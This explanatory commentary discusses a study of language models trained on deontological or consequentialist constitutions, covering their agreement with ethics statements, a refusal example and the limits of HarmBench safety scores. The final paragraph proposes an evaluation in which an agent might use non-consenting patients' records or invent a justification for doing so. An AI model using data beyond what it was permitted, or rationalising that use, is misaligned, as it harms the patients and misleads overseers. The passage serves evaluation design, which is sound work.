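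Del Pinal and colleagues also tested whether the models had picked up a particular moral outlook or had just become generally well behaved. They asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements about ethics. After narrow training, the deontological models agreed with 96% and 94% of the deontological statements, compared with 63% before. The broadly trained deontological model still agreed with 63% of them, but its agreement with utilitarian statements fell from 61% to 16%. The broadly trained consequentialist model agreed with 82% of the utilitarian statements and 13% of the deontological ones. The researchers conclude that the training brought out distinct ethical characters. These differences are large, given that the training used only a few hundred examples about other subjects.

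In one training request, a user wants ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. All four constitutions led to a refusal, but for different reasons. The consequentialist answer cites damage to trust and teamwork, whereas the deontological answer is that harming a co-worker in this way would use others merely as means to our own ends. Yet the request doesn't include the user's motive. If he only wants to hurt a colleague he dislikes, she isn't a means to anything, and on Kerstein's and Kleingeld's definitions he doesn't use her. A model trained on such answers may learn "merely as a means" as a solemn phrase for anything bad. The phrase certainly carried over to other topics. When asked about maximising happiness, a deontological model trained only on harassment requests replied that we may not "use others merely as means to this end."

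The safety scores don't test the consent clause. A model does well on HarmBench by refusing harmful requests, and Del Pinal and colleagues point out that all reasonable ethical theories tend to recommend the same responses to such requests. The consequentialist constitution has no clause about consent, yet with broad training, the consequentialist and deontological models did not differ significantly in overall safety. Agreement with statements about ethics doesn't test the clause either, because a model can agree that duties hold whatever the consequences and still take what it needs from people without asking during a task.

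To test the clause, researchers would need a task in which using people without their consent harms nobody and helps the agent do its task. Suppose an agent is studying a rare disease and can access two sets of patient records. The patients in the smaller set have agreed to the study, and those in the larger set have not. A consequentialist agent might well use the larger set if it were confident that nobody would be harmed, while an agent that followed the seventh article would use only the smaller one. The researchers could then tell the agent that the smaller set is too small to give any result, and see whether it reports that it can't finish the study or finds a reason why the patients in the larger set don't need to be asked.
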